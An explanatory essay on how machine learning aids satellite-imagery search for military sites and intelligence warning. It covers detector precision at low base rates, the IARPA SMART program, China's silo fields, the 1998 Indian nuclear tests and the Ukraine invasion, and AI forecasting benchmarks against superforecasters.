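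A known mistake should also prompt a search for similar cases, such as buildings walled off from a base since their use was last confirmed. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus, points out that no rule requires the Pentagon to pause and order an independent audit after grave civilian harm. The Minab investigators' interviews could have helped commanders avoid repeating the error, but according to Cohen, CENTCOM let only a handful of officers see the interviews while the strikes on Iran continued.

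## Searching large areas for sites nobody has listed

Analysts use broad area search to find places that have no entry in a target database. The US database described the Minab school wrongly, but it did have an entry that somebody could have corrected. Broad area search includes two tasks that people often treat as one. In the first, the analyst knows what a site looks like but not where it is, as with the star-shaped anti-aircraft sites in Cuba. In the second, nobody has described that type of site, so the analyst has to notice something odd without a pattern to compare it with.

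Machines are good at finding known types of site. Types that nobody has described are much harder to find, because developers have no labelled examples of them and can't measure recall for them.

### A search for missile sites in China

The most detailed public test of machine-assisted search comes from the University of Missouri. In *Rapid broad area search and detection of Chinese surface-to-air missile sites* (2017), Marcum, Davis and colleagues trained a neural network to search about 94,000 square kilometres of land along China's southeast coast, opposite Taiwan. An open-source list put 14 missile sites in the area, and the team deliberately included some districts with none.

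A typical site has four to six launch pads in a ring around a command post, often with a circular road joining them. The team had 94 examples from other parts of China, very few for training a neural network, so it started with a network already trained on 1.2 million ordinary photographs. The team also flipped, rotated and shifted each example and made black-and-white copies, producing 9,504 training images from each original. For negative examples, it used places five kilometres north, south, east and west of each site, where the land usually looked similar.

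The network scanned the study area with a 256-metre window that moved 64 metres at a time, so it covered most spots many times. It gave 9,278 of the roughly 19.7 million windows a confidence score of at least 99 percent. Software then grouped neighbouring detections into 2,079 candidate sites and ranked them. The candidates covered about 136 square kilometres in total, or 0.15 percent of the area searched.

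Four people with no experience of imagery analysis reviewed the candidates on a web page, pressing one key to accept and another to reject. For comparison, three students with an average of about 700 hours' experience searched the whole area by eye. The table uses the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is high only when both are high.

| | Searching by eye | Reviewing the network's candidates |
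|---|---|---|
| Searchers | Three experienced students | Four novices |
| Average time each | 59.9 hours | 42.3 minutes |
| Recall | 85.4% | 85.9% |
| Precision | 95.2% | 94.8% |
| F1 | 90.0% | 89.9% |

The network skipped about 5,000 square kilometres where the imagery was too coarse. After allowing for that, the team calculated that the assisted search was 81 times faster, counting only the time people spent searching. Processing the images took another 13 hours or so, and preparing the data and training the network took about 23. Somebody also had to collect and check the labelled examples. For a single search, this extra work could cancel out much of the time saved, but an agency that repeats the search every month would only have to do most of it once.

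The novices spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each candidate. They could probably work that fast because a ring of launch pads is distinctive, but one of them rejected four real sites. Two reviewers with more experience accepted every real site they saw and made no false identifications. They still missed one of the 16 sites now known in the area, because the software never showed it to them. The network had detected that site with 99.999 percent confidence, but in only one window, and the grouping software discarded isolated detections as probable noise.

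Two of the 16 sites weren't on the open-source list. All three students who searched by eye found both, as did five of the six people who reviewed candidates. One of the two has its launch pads in a semicircle facing Taiwan, unlike any of the other hundred or so Chinese sites in the collection. The network could evidently detect sites despite some variation in layout, but this was still a missile site with recognisable launch pads.

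The team also trained a network on 2,209 sites from around the world, which averaged about 96 percent accuracy, compared with 98 percent for the network trained only on China. Marcum and colleagues suggest that a separate network for each country may work better when sites differ between countries. That's plausible, but the team tested each network on the same kind of collection it was trained on, and the Chinese sites were more alike. A fairer comparison would test both networks on the same Chinese sites.

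The method also depends on the size of the object. *Satellite Imagery Multiscale Rapid Detection with Windowed Networks* (2018) points out that it works for finding objects of a single size, hundreds of metres across. Finding a lone launcher would require much smaller windows, and therefore many more of them to check.

### Why most flags are wrong when sites are rare

Suppose a region of 90,000 square kilometres contains 20 missile sites, and software divides it into one-kilometre-square tiles (all the numbers are invented). A detector has a recall of 0.9 and wrongly flags 0.5 percent of the tiles without a site. It finds 18 sites and raises about 450 false flags, so its precision is just under 4 percent. An analyst who spends 30 seconds on each flag needs about four hours to review them all.

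This detector classifies 99.5 percent of the tiles correctly, but its precision is low because the sites are so rare. The table shows this for the same detector in three searches.

| Tiles searched | Real sites | Sites found | False flags | Precision | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 places already under suspicion | 20 | 18 | 1 | 95% | 10 minutes |
| 90,000, a region | 20 | 18 | 450 | 4% | 4 hours |
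| 9 million, a very large country | 20 | 18 | 45,000 | 0.04% | 375 hours |

The false-flag rate would have to fall from 0.5 percent to 0.02 percent for half the flags in the regional search to be correct. Real searches can be even harder because the software examines overlapping windows. Cannaday, Davis and colleagues (2020) calculate in *Broad Area Search and Detection of Surface-to-Air Missile Sites* that a detector with 99 percent accuracy could make about 88,000 errors over 10,000 square kilometres.

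A precision of 4 percent may still be good enough. Four hours of review is far less than the 60 hours a person might need to search a region by eye. But if an analyst had to spend half an hour checking each flag against other sources, the same 468 flags would take 234 hours, and searching by eye would be quicker. So the agency needs to know how long it takes to dismiss a false alarm as well as how many there will be.

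It can also shrink the search area, for example by leaving out steep mountains if a missile site needs flat ground. If false flags are spread evenly, removing half the tiles removes half the false flags. But the search can't find a site in the tiles it leaves out, so this works best when a site physically couldn't be built there. Leaving out land only because nobody has found a site there before would defeat the purpose of the search.

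Review time also doesn't measure how many sites the detector missed, which takes a separate check.

### Using the parts of a site to reject false flags

In a 2020 study, the Missouri group returned to the same stretch of coast with a newer network, trained on 101 sites elsewhere in China. The network cut the number of candidates from about 2,100 to 354 and kept all 16 real sites, for a precision of 4.5 percent, very close to that in the invented example.

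Cannaday and colleagues then trained more detectors to find the parts of a missile site, such as launch pads, missiles and the vehicles that carry and fire them. The software looked for these parts within 150 metres of each candidate, and a small neural network combined the results. This helps rule out places such as round reservoirs, which can look like missile sites from a distance but are unlikely to have launch pads and launch vehicles.

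| Method | Candidates | Real sites among them | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-site detector only | 354 | 16 | 4.5% |
| With parts, keeping every site | 55 | 16 | 29% |
| With parts, best F1 score | 26 | 15 | 58% |

Cutting the list from 55 candidates to 26 removes 28 false flags and one real site. Reviewing a candidate takes a few seconds, so almost any agency would rather check the 28 false flags than miss the site. The stricter version makes more sense if the agency orders an expensive new satellite image for every candidate.

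These results probably overstate the method's performance somewhat. The group tried more than 200 combinations of parts, measurements and methods, and reported the ones that performed best on the same 16 sites. With so few sites, some combinations will do well partly by luck. Even without that problem, finding all 16 sites is consistent with a true recall as low as about 79 percent (95 percent confidence interval). Searching another coast with the winning combination would be a better test.

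The group also used the parts to improve the ranking. With the whole-site detector alone, real sites ranked about 63rd on average in the list of 354. The best combination of scores improved this to about 16th, compared with 8.5 for a perfect ranking. An analyst with little time could start at the top and find most of the sites early.

Looking for a site's parts requires more knowledge of the target, though. Somebody has to know that launch pads matter and have labelled pictures of them. This approach can rule out a reservoir, but it might also miss a new kind of missile site that doesn't use familiar pads or vehicles.

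### Searching for construction of any kind

A search can use a much broader description, such as construction, since most large facilities have to be built. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, took this approach in its Space-based Machine Automated Recognition Technique program. IARPA's *SMART* describes heavy construction as the program's initial use and says that large-scale monitoring could end up "erasing strategic surprise".

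The program first had to define heavy construction. According to Goldberg, Ratto and colleagues in *Automated Global-Scale Detection and Characterization of Anthropogenic Activity*, the definition included factories, offices, apartment blocks and schools on sites larger than 8,000 square metres, a little more than a football pitch. It excluded detached houses, golf courses, solar farms and roads built on their own. For each site, the software had to draw the boundary, give start and end dates and identify whether work was at the preparation, construction or finished stage. If work was still going on, the software also had to predict the end date.

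According to *Smartflow* (McVicar, Avant and colleagues, 2025), the contractors' systems received only a region and a date range and had to find their own images. This is closer to real use than a test on images chosen in advance. The images came from several complementary satellites. Landsat 8 passes over about every two weeks, but its colour images have 30-metre pixels. Sentinel-2 returns every five to ten days, with pixels as small as 10 metres. The WorldView satellites can show details of half a metre or less, but months may pass between their images of a place.

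Official construction records were often incomplete or unavailable, so annotators labelled sites by searching through more than seven years of imagery. They produced 1,174 detailed records of construction sites and 516 of changes that didn't count, across 25 regions, eight of which the test team kept secret. A second, rougher collection has more than 28,500 sites. The program wanted the labels to distinguish finer stages of construction, but annotators couldn't reliably tell them apart in the available images. The annotations are now public in Goldberg's *IARPA SMART Public Dataset*.

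The software company Kitware built one of the systems. *GeoWATCH for Detecting Heavy Construction in Heterogeneous Time Series of Satellite Images* (Crall, Greenwell and colleagues, 2024) describes its two-stage search. The first stage uses 10-metre pixels and combines a year of images from each sensor into one median image, which removes most clouds and brief changes. Software marks areas that look like construction and discards any smaller than 7,200 square metres or larger than eight square kilometres. The second stage examines the remaining areas with two-metre pixels and rejects those that show neither site preparation nor building work.

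This saves a lot of computing because only the candidates need detailed images. But the median image shows how a place looked for most of the year, so work that begins in October may hardly appear until the next year's image, which is a serious delay for an agency that wants early warning.

The test team scored the search by F1 and also measured false alarms per unit of area. *WATCH* (Greenwell, Crall and colleagues, 2024) gives results for a Kitware model that used only free Landsat and Sentinel-2 imagery. Its F1 averaged 43 percent over 17 regions and ranged from 0 to 71 percent. If precision and recall were equal, an F1 of 43 percent would mean that the software missed more than half the sites and that more than half its detections were wrong.

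The same model scored 98 percent on another common measure, the area under the ROC curve. This is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen positive example a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. It can be very high even when precision is poor, because it doesn't depend on how rare the sites are. Anyone comparing search products should therefore ask for precision and recall at the setting analysts will use.

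Crall and colleagues report that Kitware's later models did better, with F1 scores from outside evaluators rising over 18 months, including in the secret regions. Kitware says in *IARPA SMART Project Builds on Construction Detection Mission* (2024) that its team exceeded its targets for detecting construction by the end of the second phase, but it doesn't give the targets or the scores. BlackSky built another system. McVicar and colleagues showed examples of its successful detections but gave no overall figures.

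BlackSky says that tools it developed under SMART now analyse more than 20 percent of the Earth's surface (about 100 million square kilometres) every month. If those tools wrongly flagged 0.5 percent of one-kilometre tiles, as in the invented example, they would raise about 500,000 false flags a month, which would take more than 4,000 hours to review. BlackSky's real error rate must be far lower, or more software must filter the results before anyone sees them.

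Even a perfect construction detector would leave analysts with many sites to sort through. One SMART region near Dubai covers about 400 square kilometres and had more than 250 construction sites between 2014 and 2021. A correctly detected shopping centre is useless to an analyst looking for a missile factory. Some newer research concentrates on interpreting detections. *Geospatial-Temporal Sensemaking of Remote Sensing Activity Detections with Multimodal Large Language Model* (2026) uses SMART's annotations and Sentinel-2 images to study how a language model could help.

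A broad category lets the software find a facility whose final form nobody knows. But someone still has to decide which projects are interesting, and the category leaves out activity that needs little building, such as moving launchers into an existing warehouse. In IARPA (2022), SMART's program manager, Jack Cooper, said that automated search "won't ever be perfect" but could give analysts more time for high-priority questions.

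### How people found China's missile silo fields

In the summer of 2021, researchers using commercial images found three large fields of missile silos under construction in northern China. Decker Eveleth, working with Jeffrey Lewis at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, found 119 nearly identical construction sites near Yumen, in Gansu province. Matt Korda of the Federation of American Scientists then found a second field near Hami, in eastern Xinjiang, that appeared to have room for about 110 silos. Roderick Lee of the China Aerospace Studies Institute, which is part of the US Air Force, identified a third near Ordos, in Inner Mongolia.

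The main clue at Yumen and Hami was the dome-shaped shelters, which China had already used to cover silos under construction at Jilantai, a missile training area in Inner Mongolia that outside analysts had been watching. At the new fields, the shelters and cleared plots also formed a grid, with neighbouring silos about three kilometres apart. A single dome could have had other uses, but more than a hundred plots in a regular grid were much harder to explain as anything other than a silo field.

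Planet's satellites supplied much of the imagery, and they photographed remote deserts often enough for researchers to search them for recent construction. Sharper images then showed the details. Software stored and displayed the images and let the researchers go back through earlier dates. In their public accounts, the researchers describe people looking at images and don't credit an object detector with any of the three finds.

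The finds were new to the public but perhaps not to the US government. After the Hami report, US Strategic Command, which runs the country's nuclear forces, said the public had discovered what the command had been saying all along. The finds show what a few people can do with commercial imagery, but they aren't evidence that outsiders found the sites before the intelligence agencies did.

The silo fields at Yumen and Hami are only partly an example of discovering something completely unknown, though people often cite them as one. Analysts had already done the harder part at Jilantai, where they worked out that the domes were hiding silos. After that, Eveleth and Korda were looking for a known type of object in an unknown place, which a machine could in principle have done too.

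Training one would have been difficult at the time, though. Jilantai had only about 16 silos, all in one place, while the Missouri team had 94 missile sites to work with. A detector might have learned to recognise Jilantai's ground as much as the domes. Construction software like SMART's might have flagged the new fields, but its definition of heavy construction mostly covered ordinary buildings and excluded standalone roads. A person could use the few examples and also reason about where China might want to put silos, such as flat, dry land far from the coast.

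What the silos were for, and how many would ever hold missiles, took a different kind of analysis.

### Searching with an example or a description

Newer software can search with only a few examples, or even one. It relies on embeddings, which are lists of numbers a neural network produces to summarise an image. The network learns from large collections of images to give similar scenes similar numbers. An analyst can then pick a tile that shows a dome and search for the tiles whose numbers are closest to it.

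The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity. For two embeddings *a* and *b*, it is *a*·*b* divided by the product of their lengths, where *a*·*b* means multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the results. Real embeddings have dozens or hundreds of numbers, but two are enough to show the calculation. Suppose the dome tile's embedding is (0.8, 0.6), tile A's is (0.6, 0.8) and tile B's is (−0.6, 0.8). All three have length 1, so the similarity is just *a*·*b*. The dome tile's similarity to tile A is 0.48 + 0.48, or 0.96, and its similarity to tile B is −0.48 + 0.48, or 0. The software would put tile A near the top of the list and tile B much further down.

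Running the network over the archive is the slow step, and it happens only once. Each later search only compares stored numbers, so an analyst can try a dozen examples in an afternoon. The Missouri team needed most of a day to prepare and train a detector for one kind of site.

AlphaEarth Foundations, which Google DeepMind released in 2025, summarises each 10-metre square of the world's land in an embedding of 64 numbers for each year. These embeddings could help find places that resemble a known mine or a large building site. They are much less suitable for finding a missile launcher that spends one afternoon in a field, because the launcher is small and a yearly summary mostly reflects what was there for longer.

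Searching by example depends on the analyst having a good example and on the network's measure of similarity matching the analyst's. A picture of a dome in the desert also shows sand, shadows and a dirt road, so the closest matches may be other pieces of desert with dirt roads. Using several examples from different places helps, because the dome is then the main thing they share. The analyst can also mark the first results as right or wrong and use those labels to train a small classifier. Marcum and colleagues had similarly proposed feeding reviewers' decisions back into their detector.

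Tile size matters too. A dome 50 metres across covers only about 0.2 percent of a one-kilometre tile, so it may hardly affect the embedding. In a 100-metre tile it covers about 20 percent. But a region of 90,000 square kilometres contains nine million 100-metre tiles, which gives the software far more chances to return something irrelevant.

Some models can also search from a text description. Developers train them on pairs of images and captions so that an image and a matching description have similar embeddings. An analyst without an example image could then type "white domes in a desert grid". This assumes that the analyst can describe the target in words, and that the training data included enough similar captions for the model to connect those words with the target's appearance from above. "Missile silo" may work worse than "white dome", because a silo under a dome doesn't look like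 a silo.

Both kinds of search always return a ranked list of matches, so a search for domes will return results even if the region has none. An analyst who finds no domes in the top hundred can treat that as evidence of their absence only if a trial with known examples has shown that real domes usually rank that high.

NGA expects search features based on generative AI to "expand the discovery of new types of objects", but no results have been published so far. An analyst could use these tools to find a type of object for which nobody had trained a detector. But the analyst would need to start with a picture or a description, so somebody would already have to suspect what to look for.

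### Looking for anything unusual

Anomaly detection software learns what is normal and flags whatever differs most from it, so it doesn't need a picture or a description of the target. NGA wants this for its warning mission, but in 2025 Whitworth told The Cipher Brief that the agency was still working towards it by applying lessons from targeting.

One common method again uses embeddings. The software measures the distance between each tile's embedding and those of the most similar tiles elsewhere, and gives a high anomaly score to any tile with no close match. Another method uses a place's earlier images to predict how it should look now, then measures how much the new image differs from the prediction.

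Whether software noticed the Yumen silos could have depended on which of the two methods it used. A search for tiles without close matches might have given all of the roughly hundred construction sites low scores, because they looked nearly identical. Comparing each place with its own past should have worked much better, because a dome and a road had appeared in empty desert. In a growing city, however, that method would constantly flag new buildings, and a suspicious one could easily get lost among them.

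Anomaly detection also assumes that the target is unusual in a way the software measures. Most unusual tiles will have innocent explanations, such as a flooded field, a new quarry, a festival or a sensor fault. A weapons plant inside an ordinary-looking warehouse may get a very low score, especially if its owners chose the building to avoid attention.

It's also hard to know when to stop reviewing tiles. An analyst who reviews the most unusual 0.5 percent of 90,000 tiles will look at 450, whether the region holds 20 secret sites or none. At 30 seconds each, that would take just under four hours, but 30 seconds is probably too short. An analyst can quickly reject a tile that obviously isn't a missile site, but deciding that a strange structure is harmless means working out what it is, which can take an hour or more. At an hour each, the 450 tiles would keep one analyst busy for about 11 weeks.

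A more practical use is to have the software give analysts who know the region a short list of oddities, say 50 a week. Most weeks they may find nothing. But if one of them recognises something like the domes at Jilantai, the software can use that tile as an example and search the rest of the country for similar places the same day.

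## Anticipating events that the data do not contain

Satellites can photograph a missile silo, but a decision to test a bomb or invade a neighbour may exist only in the minds of a few officials, so analysts have to judge from whatever preparations they can see. Intelligence agencies call this work warning, and it makes up much of what Kalweit meant by anticipatory intelligence. Finding the right place is often easier than judging what will happen there. Analysts knew where to look before India's nuclear tests in 1998 and before Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

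### Testing rival explanations

Suppose satellite images show trucks at a nuclear test site. The country may be preparing a test or doing the same upkeep it has done for years. The analyst writes down both explanations and works out what satellite images would show if each were true. Trucks would probably appear either way. New cables running from the test shaft to a recording bunker are stronger evidence of a test, because the country needs them to measure an explosion and has little other use for them.

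| Sign | Chance of seeing it if a test is coming | Chance of seeing it during upkeep | Probability of a test after seeing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trucks near the shaft | 90% | 60% | 7% |
| Cables to the bunker | 40% | 2% | 51% |
| The same cables, if the country tries to hide them | 4% | 2% | 10% |

The last column assumes the analyst started with a 5 percent chance of a test, or odds of 5 to 95. Each sign multiplies those odds by the ratio of the two chances in its row. The ratio is 1.5 for trucks and 20 for cables, so the analyst should ask for images sharp enough to show cables, and then revise the estimate. If clear images show no cables, the chance of a test falls to about 3 percent. But if the country is hiding the cables, their absence from the images leaves the estimate at about 5 percent.

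An analyst who started with an estimate of 0.5 percent would put the chance of a test at only 9 percent after seeing the cables. The analyst could also easily count the same evidence twice, for example by treating the trucks and cables as independent signs of a test when the trucks were there to deliver the cables.

Machines can help fill in this table. Software that has counted trucks at the site for ten years can estimate how often they appear during maintenance. Kalweit wanted machines to do this sort of work, comparing trends across many places over several years and suggesting what might be happening. The column for a coming test is much harder to fill in, because at the start of 1998 India had tested a nuclear device only once, 24 years earlier.

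### India's nuclear tests, May 1998

On May 11, 1998, India set off nuclear explosions at Pokhran, in its western desert, and more two days later. The tests surprised American intelligence agencies, although Best (1998) notes in *U.S. Intelligence and India's Nuclear Tests* that the agencies had examined the site regularly, but not constantly.

The Hindu nationalist Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), which took office in India that March, had almost announced its plans by promising in its manifesto to "induct" nuclear weapons. But CIA analysts suggested in an April 13 paper, since declassified, that no change in nuclear policy was imminent (Richelson, 2006, *U.S. Intelligence and the Indian Bomb*).

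At a news conference on the official review he led, retired admiral David Jeremiah blamed an assumption among both analysts and policymakers that the BJP "would behave as we behave" (CIA, 1998). They expected a party to drop awkward promises once in office, and they couldn't see why India would accept the economic cost of testing. Jeremiah thought the BJP was in a hurry partly because its previous government had lasted only 13 days.

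Indian officials encouraged the mistake. According to AP's *CIA searching for answers behind its India-Nuclear failure* (1998), the State Department counted 20 recent high-level contacts in which Indians said they had no immediate plans to test. Pakistan's prime minister warned President Clinton in April that India was moving towards an operational nuclear force. But when a reporter asked Jeremiah about Pakistan's warnings, he replied that they had been coming "since about 1974". Warnings repeated for that long provide little evidence that a test is near, even when they turn out to be right.

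An earlier success had also made India's 1998 nuclear tests harder to anticipate. In late 1995 American satellites detected test preparations at Pokhran, although Burr (2013) describes the photographs as "as clear as mud". Many observers credit US protests with persuading India to call off that test, but the protests also gave Indian officials a better idea of what satellites could see. Analysts had now seen preparations that didn't lead to a test, which Richelson thinks may have helped convince them that India would hold back again. Jeremiah said that similar activity had gone on at the site for much of the 1990s, which made it hard to judge how unusual the last few days before the 1998 tests were.

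The CIA's director told Congress that India had deliberately chosen a season of frequent sandstorms. Blowing sand blocked the view of optical satellites and covered vehicle tracks. The United States also had radar satellites, but their orbits are easy to predict, and US officials believed that Indian crews stopped suspicious work when satellites passed overhead.

Before India's nuclear tests in May 1998, only one analyst was regularly assigned to the problem. Jeremiah's review put ten analysts on it for about five days, the equivalent of ten weeks' work for one person. Although they knew India had tested, they found only hints that something might have been happening. The clear evidence was in photographs taken six hours before the first blasts, according to a Time article excerpted in the Federation of American Scientists' *May 1998 Intelligence News* (1998). NGA's predecessor was processing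 images of India on a routine schedule, and AP reported that none of the imagery analysts responsible for India were on alert that night.

Software that examined every image on arrival might well have flagged those last photographs, but Washington would have had at most a few hours to act on them, and Jeremiah doubted that even good intelligence would have stopped India this time. Software could also have compared each new image with the previous decade's, doing the ten-week job continuously. That would have improved on one overworked analyst, but like the analyst, the software couldn't have seen through the sandstorms or watched between satellite passes.

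Jeremiah recommended that agencies consult outside experts and test contrarian views, but neither was sure to help. He conceded that some CIA analysts would say they had done that and still reached the usual answer. Best quotes a respected scholar who wrote that spring in *Foreign Affairs* that the BJP was unlikely to antagonise the United States by "going openly nuclear". A language model trained on such experts' writing could easily have reproduced the same view.

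An analyst could still have told the model to argue that India was about to test. It could have built a decent case from the manifesto and those 13 days in office. The main use of that case would have been to persuade a manager to order more frequent images of Pokhran and have somebody read them the same day. After the 1974 test, which had also surprised the United States, reviewers recommended making sure that interpreters read the images analysts had asked for. In 1998, Jeremiah complained that material was still being left unread "on the cutting room floor".

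### Russia's invasion of Ukraine, February 2022

Russia's build-up around Ukraine was public knowledge, and Defense One credits Maxar's commercial satellites with a key role in revealing it. Governments could look at many of the same pictures, but they disagreed about what Russia would do.

NDTV reports that the CIA and Britain's MI6 sent formal warnings to Kyiv in October 2021, about four months before Russia's invasion. President Zelensky and many European governments doubted them. According to Nasha Niva, France's President Macron and Germany's Chancellor Scholz still believed in February that they could talk Putin out of attacking, and both went to Moscow to try. These accounts draw on a Guardian investigation, based on more than 100 interviews, that the Taipei Times (2026) also published.

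The build-up could have been preparation for an invasion or an attempt to frighten Ukraine and the West into making concessions. Russia had also massed troops near the border in the spring of 2021, as prm.ua notes, and had not invaded. A convincing bluff would have needed many of the same tanks in the same places, so a better count of them would have done little to show which explanation was right.

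Analysts could look for preparations that a bluffer might not bother with, such as blood supplies for field hospitals, but a thorough bluffer might move those too. The United States and Britain also had detailed and accurate knowledge of the Kremlin's war plans, which was much more useful. Satellite images could support that knowledge by showing units where the plans required them, but they couldn't replace it.

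The CIA and MI6 correctly predicted the invasion but wrongly expected Russia to take over quickly. That was a separate forecast, which depended on factors such as how hard Ukrainians would fight and how well Russian units would work together. An analyst who correctly expected an invasion to go badly for Russia had a good reason to doubt that Putin would order one, which may explain some of the European scepticism.

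Best finds the same problem in several earlier surprises, including Pearl Harbor. Analysts tend to dismiss a move that looks irrational to them, even when there are signs that it's coming. Sherman Kent was in charge of preparing US intelligence estimates when one of them misjudged Soviet plans for Cuba. He later wrote of people's habit of "going for the comforting hypothesis".

### What predictive products promise

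Anyone offering to predict such events should be able to say exactly what they predict, how far ahead, and how often they raise false warnings.

In Defense One's *AI is helping the Pentagon go from finding targets to predicting threats*, Whitworth gave examples of the anomalies that NGA wants software to flag, such as an enemy truck in an unexpected place or a weapons facility that is suddenly very busy or very quiet. The software would be detecting changes that have already happened, not predicting an attack, though the changes may help an analyst anticipate one. Whitworth also spoke of models for the equipment and behaviours "that we want to prioritize", which would still search for known things. He gave no lead times or rates of false warnings.

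Maxar calls its Sentry product "predictive intelligence". One possible use is monitoring a launch site, where small changes can indicate what type of missile a country might launch, and when. Launch sites are about the best case for prediction from imagery, because some are used often enough for software to learn what usually precedes a launch. But a Maxar official described the company's work for the government more modestly, as "laying the groundwork for identifying trends and anomalies". Defense One's article on the launch of Sentry doesn't give a lead time or a false-warning rate.

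As with monitoring services, a buyer needs the complete record, including the date of each warning. Suppose a firm watches 50 launch sites for a year and issues 120 warnings, each for a launch within three days. Of the 40 launches that year, 30 follow a warning, so 90 warnings are false. The warnings are right 25 percent of the time, while a three-day period picked at random at one of these sites would include a launch less than 1 percent of the time. That accuracy is very useful if the response is to order another image, but much less useful if the response is to evacuate an embassy.

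### Tests of AI forecasting

There is far more published evidence about AI systems that forecast from text and statistics than about predictions from imagery.

In *The Limits of LLM Forecasting*, Nemkova (2026) tested whether two language models could predict a rise in violence. For each of 22 countries, the models predicted whether deaths in armed conflict over a 30-day period would exceed the recent level by more than 30 percent. This happened in 132 of 660 test cases. Nemkova compared the models with three simpler methods, and the published scores imply these counts.

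| Method | Rises in violence caught, of 132 | False warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Warn every time | 132 | 528 |
| Warn if deaths have just risen by more than 30 percent | 43 | 106 |
| Statistical formula using recent violence | 78 | 178 |
| Llama 3.3 | 110 | 346 |
| GPT-4o | 68 | 205 |

The statistical formula had the best balance of precision and recall, even though its inputs did not identify the country. Llama predicted a rise in all 210 cases from countries with little English-language news coverage. GPT-4o never predicted a rise in Israel, Iran, Belarus or Poland, so it missed all five that occurred there. The language models' predictions apparently reflected each country's reputation, much as American analysts' judgments of India had. Adding three months of data on violent events made both models worse overall.

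These models are old, though, and in the main test they had only a country's name and a date. Newer systems search for current news, break a question into parts and combine several forecasts, and they do much better.

Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs tournaments between AI systems and professional forecasters. It compares a team of ten professionals with a team of the ten best bots and hides the professionals' forecasts so that the bots can't copy them. A score of zero means the teams did equally well. Metaculus reports that the bots scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025 and −1.25 in spring 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives a summer score of −0.26, which is far too small a gap to show that the professionals were better. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

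ForecastBench, another test, compares AI with superforecasters, people with unusually accurate forecasting records. It uses the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, the best model scored 0.101 and the superforecasters 0.081. The institute then expected AI to match the superforecasters in late 2026. In July 2026 it announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems were already statistically indistinguishable from them.

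Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes this. Its *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts date from 2024 and came from people working largely alone, although superforecasters do better in teams. The institute acknowledges the first problem and planned a new human round for the fall. Good Judgment also objects that some models may copy the prediction-market prices available to them. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that no entrant had clearly beaten those prices by August, but neither had the superforecasters.

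Metaculus' results are harder to dismiss because its professionals made new forecasts each season. Typical questions in the spring tournament were how many vehicles Tesla would deliver and whether OpenAI would file to sell shares. AI has roughly caught up with very good human forecasters on questions like these. But geopolitics was only one of 17 categories, and the headline score averages all of them.

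As with detectors, an average score can hide poor results on rare events. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions about possible coups and invasions, and five of the events happen. A forecaster who gives every event a 0.5 percent chance gets an excellent Brier score of 0.0050 without warning anyone. Another forecaster, who gives the five events that happen a 50 percent chance and the rest 0.5 percent, scores 0.0013. The second forecaster would be far more useful to a government, but their scores differ by less than a fifth of the gap that once separated the best model from the superforecasters.

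Testing AI on famous past surprises doesn't solve this problem, because current models were trained on text that describes India's 1998 nuclear tests and Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) avoids that overlap by using a conflict that began after the models' training had ended, and tests how well they reason with the information available at each stage. An agency could similarly have an AI system forecast current events, then seal the forecasts and score them later. It should also have the system list rival explanations and the signs that would distinguish them, and then check which signs appeared.

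### Whether anticipation will remain human work

One argument that anticipation will stay human work is that machines may have little room to do better. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams of them, at forecasting geopolitical events. They think much of the error in these forecasts comes from chance, and that good human forecasters are already close to the limit of possible accuracy.

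Parity is consistent with that prediction, but it does little to protect human work. The same article describes an AI forecast that took five minutes and cost $8. At that price, an agency could spend $4,000 a week to ask 500 questions about possible wars, coups and weapons tests, far more questions than a human team could research. If the forecasts were well calibrated and 50 of them gave a 10 percent chance, about five of those 50 events would happen. Analysts could concentrate on the 50 and look for signs that would separate the five from the rest.

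Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, wrote in 2025 that the best models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), de Neufville reports a change of mind, arguing that people often rely on judgment because a full analysis would take too long, and that a machine can do that analysis. De Neufville now asks how much human supervision AI forecasters still need.

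This argument is strong for questions with plenty of relevant history and weaker for events without close precedent, though people are bad at predicting those too. Alexander (2026) gives an example in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. In the summer of 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave only a 5 percent chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of mathematical problems, by the end of the year, and AI solved one. One surprise doesn't prove that 5 percent was wrong, but Alexander says both groups have underestimated AI progress every year.

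Alexander also reports that about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, which ask how likely one thing is if another happens. Experts he spoke to thought the systems were still behind top superforecasters on these questions. Warning depends heavily on them, because an analyst has to estimate what a satellite would show if a country were about to attack. The systems may well improve, and the Forecasting Research Institute is preparing a test that should measure whether they do.

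The claim that only people can anticipate events is already hard to defend when the question is clearly stated. People still have an advantage when the question is new or the important evidence is secret, but the second advantage is partly due to their access to that evidence. Neither a person nor an AI system could have learned the Kremlin's war plans from pictures of tanks, but if an agency gave an AI system the reports on those plans, it could weigh them alongside the imagery.

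Someone also has to persuade decision makers to act on a forecast. In 2021 the United States and Britain correctly forecast that Russia would invade Ukraine and had four months to convince their allies, but many still didn't believe them. De Neufville points out that decision makers need to know why something is likely and what would change the odds. If Zelensky had received only a machine's estimate of an 80 percent chance of invasion, he would have had little reason to trust it over his own judgment.

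## Checking what the machine flags and what it passes over

Analysts who review a machine's flags also have to decide how far to trust it, sometimes hundreds of times a day. Trusting it too much can lead to two kinds of error. An analyst may confirm a round reservoir as a missile site because the software flagged it, which psychologists call an error of commission. Or the analyst may miss a real missile site because the software didn't flag it, which is an error of omission. Both are forms of automation bias.

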